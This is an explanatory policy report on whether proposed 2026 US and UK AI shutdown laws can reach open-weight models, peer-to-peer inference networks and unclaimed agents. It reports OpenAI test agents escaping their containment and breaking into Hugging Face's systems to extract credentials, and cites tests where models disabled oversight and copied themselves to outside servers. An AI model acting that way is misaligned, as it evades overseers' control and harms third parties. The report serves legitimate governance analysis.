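# Whether government shutdown powers can reach decentralised AI systems that no single operator controls

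## What a shutdown order requires, and which AI systems lack a single operator

An AI shutdown order is a binding government instruction to stop, suspend or restrict an AI system in an emergency. Lawmakers in the United States and the United Kingdom proposed powers to issue such orders in 2026, on the assumption that someone can carry them out. A company that runs an AI system as a service can do so. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the result was in effect a global shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). But when a developer has published a model as a file, thousands of people may hold complete copies, and taking down the original does not affect those copies. *Beyond the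 Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of published models, points out that nobody can recall such a model after its release. People who have the file can also get round the model's safeguards by training it further.

The file contains the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, billions of them in a large model. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run inference, which means using the trained model to produce outputs. The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The operator is the person or organisation that runs a particular copy and can stop it. A host is a company that runs models for customers on its own or rented servers, whether or not it developed them.

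The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets users reach the model only through a service. The developer is therefore usually also the operator, and can watch what its customers do. When Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned their accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* contrasts this example with open-weight models, whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download, run and modify. When people run these models on their own hardware, the developer has no accounts to ban and may never learn what they are doing.

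The event that pushed shutdown powers up the legislative agenda involved closed models. In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a popular hub for sharing open models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that a research model the company had never meant to release was mainly responsible. Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, and their announcement cited the breach, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026). But the breach did not prompt the drafting, because the bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is stamped July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. In an August interview posted by the Office of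 Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), Lieu blamed "advanced closed-weight models" for the hacks that made the bill urgent.

### The five steps of a shutdown order

A government that wants to stop an AI system by order has to get through five steps:

1. Somebody detects the danger.
2. Somebody identifies the system behind it, meaning both the model and the machines that run it.
3. The government finds an addressee, the person or organisation that the order legally binds.
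4. The addressee carries the order out.
5. The government verifies that the system has stopped.

The AI Kill Switch Act sets out the same sequence, from an official finding that an incident has occurred to an audit of the company's compliance.

In the Hugging Face case, one company was responsible for the models, the machines and the response, so no outsider had to work out whom to contact. The slow step was detection. Agents (AI systems that take actions through software, accounts or tools instead of only answering questions) left their first unauthorised message on an OpenAI server on May 12. A team inside the company saw some of this activity in late May, but the people who later handled the security response did not learn of its significance. The alert that exposed the activity came on July 19, eight days after the agents had begun extracting credentials from Hugging Face's machines.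 OpenAI began stopping the test runs the same day, connected them to the intrusion a day later, and later quarantined the research model's weights.

Carrying out an order is also physically easy when the operator owns the machines. *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall's article for Scientific American, quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, as saying that cutting the servers' power or network connection may be enough. The operator still has to cooperate, and DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that the American bill would leave the government relying on profit-driven companies for that cooperation. Vermeer adds that defenders have to know where the system is running, a condition that has more to do with the second step. He calls doing the same thing worldwide "an almost impossible thing to do".

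When many parties share control, the third step fails. The government may find plenty of people to order, but none whose compliance would stop the whole system. The steps on either side, identification and verification, also become harder. Identifying a closed model can mean locating one company's servers, but identifying a system with shared control means searching for every copy. Verification cannot be completed, because an inspector can confirm that a particular machine is off but not that no other copy is running elsewhere.

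### Five test cases

AI systems range from ones that a single company can switch off to ones that nobody answers for. Five cases mark out the range.

**In case 1, only the developer serves a closed model.** The developer is therefore also the operator, and it controls the servers that hold the weights. OpenAI's internal research model was an extreme example because it had no outside customers.

**Case 2 is an open-weight model that several companies host in several countries.** Each host is a known business with staff, customers and an address, so it can receive an order. According to a commentary in Tech Policy Press, a US ban would reach both Hugging Face, where people download weights, and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where many would run them, but enforcing it against facilities and companies outside US jurisdiction would be a problem. If one host complies, the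 others go on serving the same model, and that host's customers can move to them.

**Case 3: the same model on privately owned machines.** SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project of two security research groups, scanned the internet for 293 days and found 175,000 machines in 130 countries running Ollama, a program that lets people run open models themselves. A steady core of 23,000 produced most of the activity. Nearly half of the machines had settings that let a model execute code or interact with outside systems. The largest share, a little over 30 percent, was in China, with the United States, Germany and France among the countries that followed (The Hacker News, 2026). The machines were on both cloud and home networks. A shutdown order for a machine on a cloud network could go to the cloud company or the owner, but an order for a machine in somebody's home could go only to the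 owner. These figures are a minimum for private use because they leave out copies that cannot be reached from the public internet, such as one on an offline laptop.

**Case 4** is a peer-to-peer network in which each participant supplies computing power or holds part of a model. A participant can withdraw a machine but cannot shut down the network.

**Case 5: an agent that works through rented servers and accounts, with no operator who answers for it.** Whoever started the agent may have used a false name or abandoned it, but the agent still depends on other people's services. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from the software company Salesforce that blocks the credentials an agent needs to do its work. A business can use it on agents in its own systems. The equivalent power over an agent that nobody claims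 is split among the companies that rent out the servers and issue the accounts. Each of those services is a control point, meaning something that a system needs and that an identifiable party can withdraw.

### How a peer-to-peer network handles a request

Peer-to-peer inference began as a way to run models too large for the memory of an ordinary graphics card. BLOOM, a large open-weight model released in 2022, has 176 billion weights, which take up 352 gigabytes at the usual precision. Holding it would take 44 graphics cards with 8 gigabytes each, or 22 if the weights were stored at half the precision. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets strangers pool their machines over the internet to do this. The system relies on a language model's division into layers, which are blocks of computation that data passes through in a fixed order. Each volunteer's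 machine holds a run of consecutive layers and lists them in a directory spread across the participants. A user's computer measures its connection to nearby machines, picks the fastest chain that covers every layer, turns the prompt into numbers and sends them down the chain. The last layer's output determines the next word or piece of a word, and the process repeats. With 14 small servers in homes and university labs across Europe and North America, Petals repeated this process slightly less than once per second.

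Petals now looks dormant, as the software index ecosyste.ms shows no change to its code for over a year. McKelvey's *Mesh LLM* (July 2026) describes a more recent network of the same name. According to the network's documentation, a user installs a program of about 18 megabytes, then runs a single command that downloads a model if the machine needs one and joins a public network. The user's chat application then sends its requests to an address on the user's own computer, as though the model were there.

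The program checks which model the request names. If the local graphics card is running that model, the answer comes from there. If another participant has the model loaded, the program forwards the request over a direct connection. If the model is too big for any single machine, several machines split it, with layers 0 to 15 on one, say, and 16 to 31 on the next, and each passes its intermediate results along. In all three cases, the chat application receives an ordinary reply that doesn't identify the machines that produced it.

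The network has no central server. Participants find out from each other who has which model, and each machine is identified by a cryptographic key instead of a name. The project runs two relays, in different regions, for machines that cannot connect directly. The project could presumably be ordered to shut those down, but machines that can connect directly would not need them.

These networks also recover from losing members, because volunteers' computers often go offline. In Petals, the user's computer keeps a record of what it has sent to each machine, so that when one disappears it can find a replacement and send the same data again. If every machine holding certain layers drops out, the remaining machines change which layers they hold to fill the gap. Mesh LLM keeps machines on standby, which notice within about a minute that a model has lost its last server and can start serving it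 if people are still requesting it. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested a third system on volunteers' machines. Each machine republishes its speed every second or two, and the system works out the best chain for each request, sometimes combining layers from different copies of the model. Two requests from the same user a minute apart may therefore run on different computers. These networks would handle a machine switched off by the police like any other machine that goes offline, although they weren't designed with governments in mind.

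A peer-to-peer AI network can still have a single operator. In *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, Lin and Zhang (2026) propose a market in which owners of idle graphics cards sell inference to strangers, starting with one operator in charge. That operator would run the gateway that receives requests and assigns them to card owners, and would be responsible for delivery and payment. Over four stages it would give up control of the computing power, the records, the checking of work and finally the payments. By the last stage, several operators would follow the same rules, and the network would keep running if any one of them left. BeeNet, the paper's live example, is at the first stage, so an order to its operator would stop the service today, though not the models on the owners' machines. The evidence that BeeNet uses independent owners is weak, because Lin and Zhang took their description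 from the operator's own pages and all 32 of their test requests returned the same hardware label.

### Many operators, or no identifiable operator

In cases 3 and 4, every machine has someone who controls it. The owner of a computer running an open model can turn it off, and a court that knows who the owner is can order them to. A participant in a split model may hold only sixteen layers rather than a working model, but can still withdraw that part. The government's difficulty in these cases is the number of people it would have to order. In case 5, the government might know what the agent is doing, and even which rented server it is running on, and still have no operator to order. It has to turn instead to the companies whose services the agent uses, which did not start the agent and may not know that it exists. A peer-to-peer network can come close to the same problem if its participants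 know one another only by their cryptographic keys and investigators cannot match those keys to people.

How much the lack of a single operator matters depends on whether the government needs to stop one copy of a model or all of them. If a criminal uses an open model on a particular server to attack a hospital, switching off that server interrupts the attack, even if other copies keep running elsewhere. Vermeer thinks local measures of this kind could have been enough for the incidents seen so far. The government needs to stop every copy only when the model itself is dangerous, so that anyone who has it could cause the same harm. If the model is closed and its weights have never left the developer's servers, a single order can stop one copy or all of them. For an open-weight model on commercial hosts, the government needs an order for each host, in each country where one operates. On private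 machines, even a successful order may not have a lasting effect, because the owner can download the model again from any site that still carries it.

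## Ordering the company that runs the model

Governments have four broad ways to deal with an AI system they may need to stop. They can give orders to the company that runs it, give orders to the data centres and networks it depends on, control models before anyone publishes them, or accept that some systems will keep running and focus on defence and tracing. The main American shutdown bills of 2026 take the first approach. A handful of large companies train and run the most capable models, so the sponsors reason that a duty on those companies would cover most of the current danger.

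### The argument for binding large developers

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, made this argument when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The announcement from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), quotes him on the move "from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions". His examples include financial transactions and transport systems. He wants the federal government to have "clear authority and process" for shutting down a system that goes wrong. Moran thinks AI should keep advancing, and that "stewardship" means making sure people can still control what they build.

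Groups backing the bill give several reasons for it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI points out that no law guarantees that the companies with the most powerful models can shut one down. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network expects the duty to help business, because developers who can stop their agents will win customers that their competitors can't. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute cites controlled tests in which advanced models tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves onto outside servers. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, who worries about human extinction, calls the bill "a great step in the right direction" but says more work is necessary.

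Training a leading model costs so much that few companies can do it, so a new and dangerous ability will usually appear first in a model that one of them runs on its own servers. Until somebody publishes a model with the same ability, one order can stop every copy. The company already has the engineers, accounts and logs it needs to comply, so the order is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent. Both incidents that Lieu's office cites, the Hugging Face intrusion and the June dispute over Anthropic's models, involved companies of this kind.

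Sponsors of a second House bill, the FRONTIER Act, reason similarly. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, praised the bill for "focusing only on the handful of companies" leading the field, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A duty on those companies can be useful even if it applies to no one else, though how useful depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

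### How the June order took effect

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's June order by letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and withdrew the two models named in it, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The letter covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company had no reliable way to identify them. An online service may know a customer's billing address and the country they connect from, but neither shows citizenship, so a French engineer in Chicago looks the same as an American one.

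The government probably framed the order around nationality because of the law it was using. It did not publish its legal basis, but Rozenshtein thinks the department most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The regulations also let the department impose a licence requirement on a company by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation, as it had already done to block sales of advanced chips to China.

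It is uncertain whether the regulations cover this. People who use a model through a service never receive its weights, and export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought the existing law was inadequate.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the tester had found a narrow gap exposing a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models shared.

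Lieu's office cites the episode in arguing for the Kill Switch Act, saying that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" because it had no better one. The order is good evidence for the speed the sponsors promise. It worked within hours because one company controlled every server that ran the models. Nobody has that control over an open-weight model, and export rules largely do not cover published material.

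### What the AI Kill Switch Act requires

The bill would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. The bill would apply only to AI systems above a certain size. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a system qualifies if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing U.S. cloud computing prices.

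The threshold is a dollar amount, so the amount of computing it allows will change as prices change. If an hour on an AI chip rents for $2, then $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours. If the rent falls to $1, a developer can use 100 million chip-hours before the bill applies. The text also doesn't specify which date's prices the Secretary should use, so a model might qualify when its developer trains it and fall below the threshold later.

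The duties fall on what the bill calls a "covered entity", and the definition has three conditions:

1. The company operates a qualifying system, or a larger system that contains one.
2. It makes the technology available to third parties through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
3. Together with its affiliates, meaning companies under common control, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

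A company almost certainly has to meet all three conditions, although the text does not join them with "and". The definition requires an entity to satisfy "the following requirements", whereas the drafters wrote "any of the following" where one item from a list is enough. The bill also exempts anyone who runs a system, or offers it to others, "for personal, academic, or non-commercial utilization only".

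Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring covered companies to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Companies would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it. In writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the system's output, reducing its computing power, disabling a capability, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. A backup would matter if, for example, an electricity company had built the model into its control room.

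These graduated measures would not have solved Anthropic's problem in June. A company can suspend accounts selectively only if it knows enough about their holders, and the bill does not require it to check nationality.

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The bill lists four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
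- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A risk alone would not be enough for an order, though some supporters suggest otherwise. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation praises the bill for letting the government act on a "credible risk of catastrophic harm". Only the item about deaths and damage requires anyone to have suffered harm, so concealment, for example, could justify an order by itself.

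Lieu's office says the bill addresses both of the year's incidents, but neither fits the definition easily. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that agents inside another company's systems had plainly left theirs. OpenAI could respond that the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing". The June order followed a demonstration that someone could bypass Fable's safeguards. Neither side claimed the model had hidden anything, resisted a shutdown or caused deaths, so Homeland Security would have struggled to issue the same order under this bill.

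Once an order arrives, the company must comply as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and records, and notify users where possible. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime, and the request fails if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for orders.

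The penalty would be up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions and up to $2 million a day for other violations. A company that barely meets the revenue condition earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so the larger penalty would be nearly 15 times that daily revenue. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, $20 million is about 15 percent of a day's revenue, and it might decide to pay the penalty while it disputed the order.

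### The bill applied to the five test cases

**Case 1, a closed model that only its developer serves**, is the one the bill suits best. A large developer meets the conditions through its commercial products, and the duties then seem to extend to all its qualifying systems, including a research model with no customers. The revenue condition excludes some developers that the sponsors presumably want to cover. A laboratory could spend a billion dollars on training and be exempt because it had not yet sold anything. If its revenue passed the threshold in January, it would stay exempt until the following January, because the test uses the previous year's revenue.

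A closed model could also leave its developer's control. The bill treats a system's unauthorised access to its own weights as an example of loss of control, which is sensible given the tests Chaudhry mentions. But if the system then copied itself to someone else's server, an order to the developer would stop only the developer's copies.

**In case 2, several companies host an open-weight model.** Suppose that ten independent companies each operate the model, offer it to customers, and earned $60 million from it last year. The model took well over $100 million of computing to develop. A single company with their combined revenue of $600 million would exceed the bill's $500 million threshold, but the bill adds up revenue only within a company and its affiliates. It therefore covers none of the ten hosts, and the Secretary could not order any of them to stop.

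The result changes if the revenue is less evenly spread. If one host earned $510 million and the other nine earned $10 million each, the total would still be $600 million, but an order against the largest host could shut down the source of 85 percent of paid use. Its customers could then move to the other nine hosts.

A big cloud company might fall within the bill because of revenue from its other products. The condition refers to revenue from "such technology", which could mean one model or every qualifying system the company sells. On the wider reading, a cloud company that earns $500 million from several leading models would have duties under the bill, and those duties might extend to the open-weight model too. A specialist host that earns $60 million in total would fall outside the bill on either reading.

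**Case 3 is the same model on privately owned machines.** The owner operates the model but normally doesn't offer it to anyone else, so the owner is not a covered entity. This leaves out the hobbyist with a gaming computer, whom the exemption would protect anyway, but also a bank that runs its own copy for 50,000 employees.

**In case 4, volunteers run a model together over a peer-to-peer network.** They earn nothing, so the non-commercial exemption would usually apply. It also isn't clear that someone whose machine holds sixteen of the model's layers "operates" the system. A paid network with a central gateway, like BeeNet, has an operator that might be covered, but only once that operator's revenue from the technology reached $500 million.

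In **Case 5, an agent that nobody claims**, the Secretary's power depends on where the agent's model runs. If the agent uses a closed model through an account with a covered company, the Secretary could order the company to suspend that account once a covered incident had occurred, without anyone having to find out who opened it. The Secretary could do this because the company operates the model, even if nobody can identify the agent's operator. The Secretary would have no such power over an agent that runs an open-weight model on a rented server, because the company renting out the server would not normally be a covered entity for that model.

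The definition of an incident refers to the technology, regardless of who runs it. The Secretary could therefore formally determine that a covered incident had occurred on thousands of private machines and still have no one to address an order to.

### Whose intention counts after a user modifies the model

The bill describes loss of control as a system pursuing a goal that is "not a goal intended by the developer or operator". The developer and operator of a closed model are usually the same company, but an open-weight model can be run by someone who has no connection to its developer and has opposing goals.

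Suppose a developer publishes a model that refuses to write malicious software. A criminal downloads it, trains it further until it no longer refuses, and uses it to attack hospitals. The model is doing what its operator wants and what its developer tried to prevent. If loss of control requires a goal that neither of them intended, this case doesn't qualify, because the criminal intended the goal. If the goal only has to be unintended by one of them, almost any misuse the developer would have disapproved of counts as loss of control.

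The bill's examples favour the narrower reading. They refer to a system acting against the instructions of its developer or operator "as the case may be", which suggests that the relevant person is whoever is in charge of that copy. But the bill defines neither "developer" nor "operator", and someone who retrains a model could be both. The same doubt affects the item about deaths and damage, which refers to conduct "unintended by a developer or operator". On the narrower reading, that item might not cover a deliberate attack that killed a hundred people.

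This produces an odd difference between closed and open models. If the criminal attacked the hospitals through a closed model's online service, he would be a customer, and the company would be both developer and operator. The company would not have intended the attack, so the Secretary could argue that a covered incident had occurred. The same attack from a private copy might not qualify, because the criminal would be the operator and would have intended it. The drafters were mainly concerned with systems that escape their operators' control. The bill may not reach someone who deliberately misuses an open-weight model, even when the government knows who that person is.

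### How far the Secretary could extend the bill

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that, the Secretary must update by rule what counts as a covered entity and a covered technology. Both definitions begin with the words "except as otherwise provided", so a rule could apparently change the dollar figures. The Secretary must consider factors including "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available", which is the bill's clearest opening for covering open-weight models.

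The easiest change would be to lower the revenue threshold from $500 million to $50 million. All ten hosts in the example would then be covered entities, and the government could send an order to each. The Secretary would also have to weigh the cost to small businesses, which might protect the smallest hosts. Dropping the requirement to serve third parties could bring in the bank. A more ambitious rule could treat publishing weights as making technology available, and so cover a developer that publishes a model without running it for anyone.

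The Secretary's power to update the definitions is subject to the exemption, so a rule could not cover people who run models only for personal, academic or other non-commercial purposes. Hobbyists and most volunteer networks would therefore stay outside the bill. Some publishers might too, because a developer could release weights under a licence that allows only research and personal use, then claim the exemption, even though the licence doesn't physically prevent commercial use.

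The bill is also unclear about what a publisher would have to do. It requires a company to be able to stop inference "of a covered technology of such covered entity". If that means only the copies the company runs, a publisher could comply by switching off its own servers while the model kept running everywhere else. If it means every copy of the model, no company that publishes weights could comply, and the rule would amount to a ban on publishing large models. Congress could pass such a ban explicitly, but a power to update two definitions in a bill about emergencies probably does not extend that far.

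A determined Secretary could probably extend the bill to most commercial hosts in the United States. That would help substantially in case 2, but it would do little about volunteers and private users, and nothing about an agent whose operator no one can find.

### Whom the other measures bind

Other lawmakers have proposed different limits. In October, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) wrote in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remained "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a shutdown under these proposals and what it would shut off.

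The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill sets the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Any organisation that has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer" and can receive an emergency order. The bill has revenue thresholds for some of its other duties but not for this one, so a laboratory with such a model could receive an order even if it had no sales.

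The bill also covers modified models in more detail than the Kill Switch Act does. Unless it provides otherwise, an order applies to any version made by changing the named model's weights, whether by further training, compression or merging with another model, and to later models trained in substantial part on the named model's outputs. At first sight, this seems to cover every descendant of an open-weight model.

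But the list of people the order binds is much shorter than the list of models it covers. It binds the developer, its affiliates and their successors, along with anyone who knows about the order and "acts in concert or participation" with them in the suspended activity. The wording resembles the formula federal courts use for injunctions. A host that shares revenue with the developer under a contract might well be acting in concert with it. A host that simply downloaded the weights and set up its own service probably isn't, and neither is a person running the model at home, so the order could cover their copies without binding them.

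The government might be able to reach such a host if the host retrained an open-weight model before offering it. The bill counts the original training run towards a modified model's total computing power, so the government could argue that the host had itself trained a frontier model and was therefore a frontier developer. But the definition can also mean that a company must have used that much computing power itself, in which case the argument fails.

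The two House bills also differ in how officials could change their coverage. The Kill Switch Act lets the Secretary of Homeland Security broaden or narrow its definitions. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official in charge of AI security could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so such changes could only reduce the number of developers the bill covers.

The bills would also conflict if Congress passed both as they stand. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes the FRONTIER Act's procedure as the exclusive means for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorise such a restriction only by expressly referring to that procedure, and the Kill Switch Act doesn't mention it. A developer could therefore challenge a Homeland Security order as unenforceable. As written, the exclusivity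 clause protects only a frontier developer's activities, so it would not stop Congress from creating a separate power over independent hosts.

Neither House bill had come to a vote by September 16, when WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed both as under consideration. The House was due to leave at the end of that week until after the midterm elections. The FRONTIER Act, now numbered H.R. 9925, was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could be eligible for a floor vote in December.

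Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which has a House counterpart from Thomas Kean. The bill would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch. The company, not the government, would decide when to use it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy's description of the bill refers to selling, so it is unclear whether the requirement would apply to a developer that gives its weights away. Even if it did, anyone with the published file would control the switch and could remove it.

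Kennedy asked the Senate on September 16 to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that an open-ended duty could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. He offered a bipartisan study committee, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. The objection blocked unanimous consent but did not defeat the bill. However, Stanciuc (2026) had reported a day earlier, in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, that there was no timetable for an ordinary vote.

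California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on AI in the same month. He needed no vote to issue it, but outside a declared emergency, an executive order directs the state's own agencies and cannot create a new duty for a private company unless a statute authorises it.

Two years earlier, on September 29, 2024, Newsom had vetoed a bill of that kind, SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The bill defined this as stopping a model's training and all copies and modified versions "controlled by a developer". Developers would therefore not have had to shut down copies in other people's hands, a question the Kill Switch Act leaves open. Newsom objected to the bill on other grounds, arguing in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense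 of security, because smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be just as dangerous.

SB 1047 would also have bound some companies that had never trained a model. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run a model, even if the model's developer had no control over that copy.

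## Ordering data centres, cloud companies and networks

SB 1047's duty on computing clusters is an example of the second approach, which gives orders to the companies that supply what an AI system runs on. Serving a large model to many users takes racks of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and a fast connection, usually in a building with an owner and an address. Each of these gives a government a way to control the system. For example, the company that owns the building can cut the power even if nobody knows who started the model.

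That company can comply without having trained the model or knowing who did, so it makes no difference whether the weights are public or the developer is in another country. There are also relatively few companies to order. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, told MPs on June 16, 2026 that Amazon and Microsoft held an estimated 70 to 80 percent of the public cloud market, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Her concern was reliance on two American suppliers.

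### New clause 12

By early June, the Labour MP Alex Sobel had proposed a shutdown power on this basis in new clause 12, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates Britain's rules for protecting essential services against cyber attacks. Seven other Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one Plaid Cymru MP and an independent signed it. ControlAI, the campaign group that also supports the American AI Kill Switch Act, backed it. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, suggested in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* that the power could be used to stop cyber attacks launched from British data centres, or to stop anyone developing superintelligent AI in Britain. He argued that Britain isn't truly sovereign on AI unless it can shut it down.

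UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would allow regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system "used or deployed by a data centre". Ministers would have to write the regulations before anyone could use these powers. The clause doesn't specify who would receive a direction, but presumably data-centre operators would, since it places its duties on them.

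The minister could act only in an "AI security or operational emergency". This means having reasonable grounds to believe three things:

1. There is a security or operational compromise of at least one relevant network or information system.
2. An AI system used or deployed by a data centre caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether or not the AI acted autonomously.
3. The compromise poses a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

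This test is easier to meet than the AI Kill Switch Act's in some respects. The catastrophe need not have happened yet, and the test covers a criminal who deliberately uses a model to attack hospitals as well as a model that escapes control. But it requires a compromised network, so the minister could not use the power solely because a model had taught someone to make a biological weapon.

An AI system is "used or deployed" only if someone has made it available to a substantial number of individuals in the United Kingdom, or to providers and operators of essential services. The clause gives no figure for "substantial". The emergency test also uses the phrase "used or deployed", so this definition also limits the power to close whole data centres.

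Neither of Miotti's examples clearly meets this definition. A superintelligent model that is still in development is not available to the public. A criminal who rents a British server and runs a private copy of an open-weight model has not made that copy available to anyone else. The government could argue that the model is widely available from other sources, but then almost any copy of a popular open-weight model would qualify, however few people used it.

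The regulations would have to require operators of data centres that train or run AI to install the equipment they need to comply, keep a secure channel to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, the operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening.

Failing to meet the requirements would be an offence. The listed requirements mostly concern preparation, so the regulations would presumably need to add a duty to obey the direction. The regulations could also let officials close the premises or turn off the systems themselves, even before the operator refused, if the minister reasonably believed that someone had committed the offence, was committing it or might be about to.

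The operator would then get written notice and reasons as soon as reasonably practicable. The text refers to action already taken, although Computer Weekly described the notice as coming before a shutdown. The operator could apply to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, add new ones or order compensation. The minister would also have to report any direction to Parliament within seven days.

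The Bill regulates a data centre if it can supply at least 1 megawatt of power to the computers inside, or at least 10 megawatts if an organisation runs it only for its own use. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the minister handling the Bill in committee, said that capacity is a proxy for a data centre's importance, and that smaller sites could come under the Bill as critical suppliers to essential services.

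A server with eight leading AI chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so a 1-megawatt site can power about 100 such servers. A host with a dozen of these servers in its own building would use about 120 kilowatts, far below either threshold, and could still serve a large open-weight model. New clause 12 uses the Bill's definition of a data centre, but it is unclear whether a site must also meet the thresholds.

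### Why the government refused

Sobel told the Commons on June 16 that almost all digital activity relies on data centres and that having them in Britain allows the government to regulate them. Other speakers were more concerned about foreign control. Onwurah cited the American order that had just cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's Fable 5, and asked how the government would protect its digital plans from such decisions. Another MP described hundreds of buses that Norway and Denmark had imported from China and then found to contain kill switches that could have disabled whole transport networks. New clause 12 would carry a similar risk, because an attacker who got into the channel that lets a minister switch off a data centre could use it to do the same.

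MPs voted on three amendments that day, but not on Sobel's. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists votes on a digital sovereignty strategy and a register of foreign powers. Beyond the Vote's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Remaining Stages* (2026) includes the third vote, on sharing information with countries that cannot guarantee a fair trial.

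Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had proposed a revised clause in the House of Lords by August 14. His version, in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would put the same duties on "AI providers", meaning anyone who deploys AI systems on a substantial scale, and add prison sentences of up to two years. It would also widen the emergency test to cover any AI system operating from a data centre, whether or not the public can use it, so an unreleased model or a criminal's private copy could count as the cause of an emergency.

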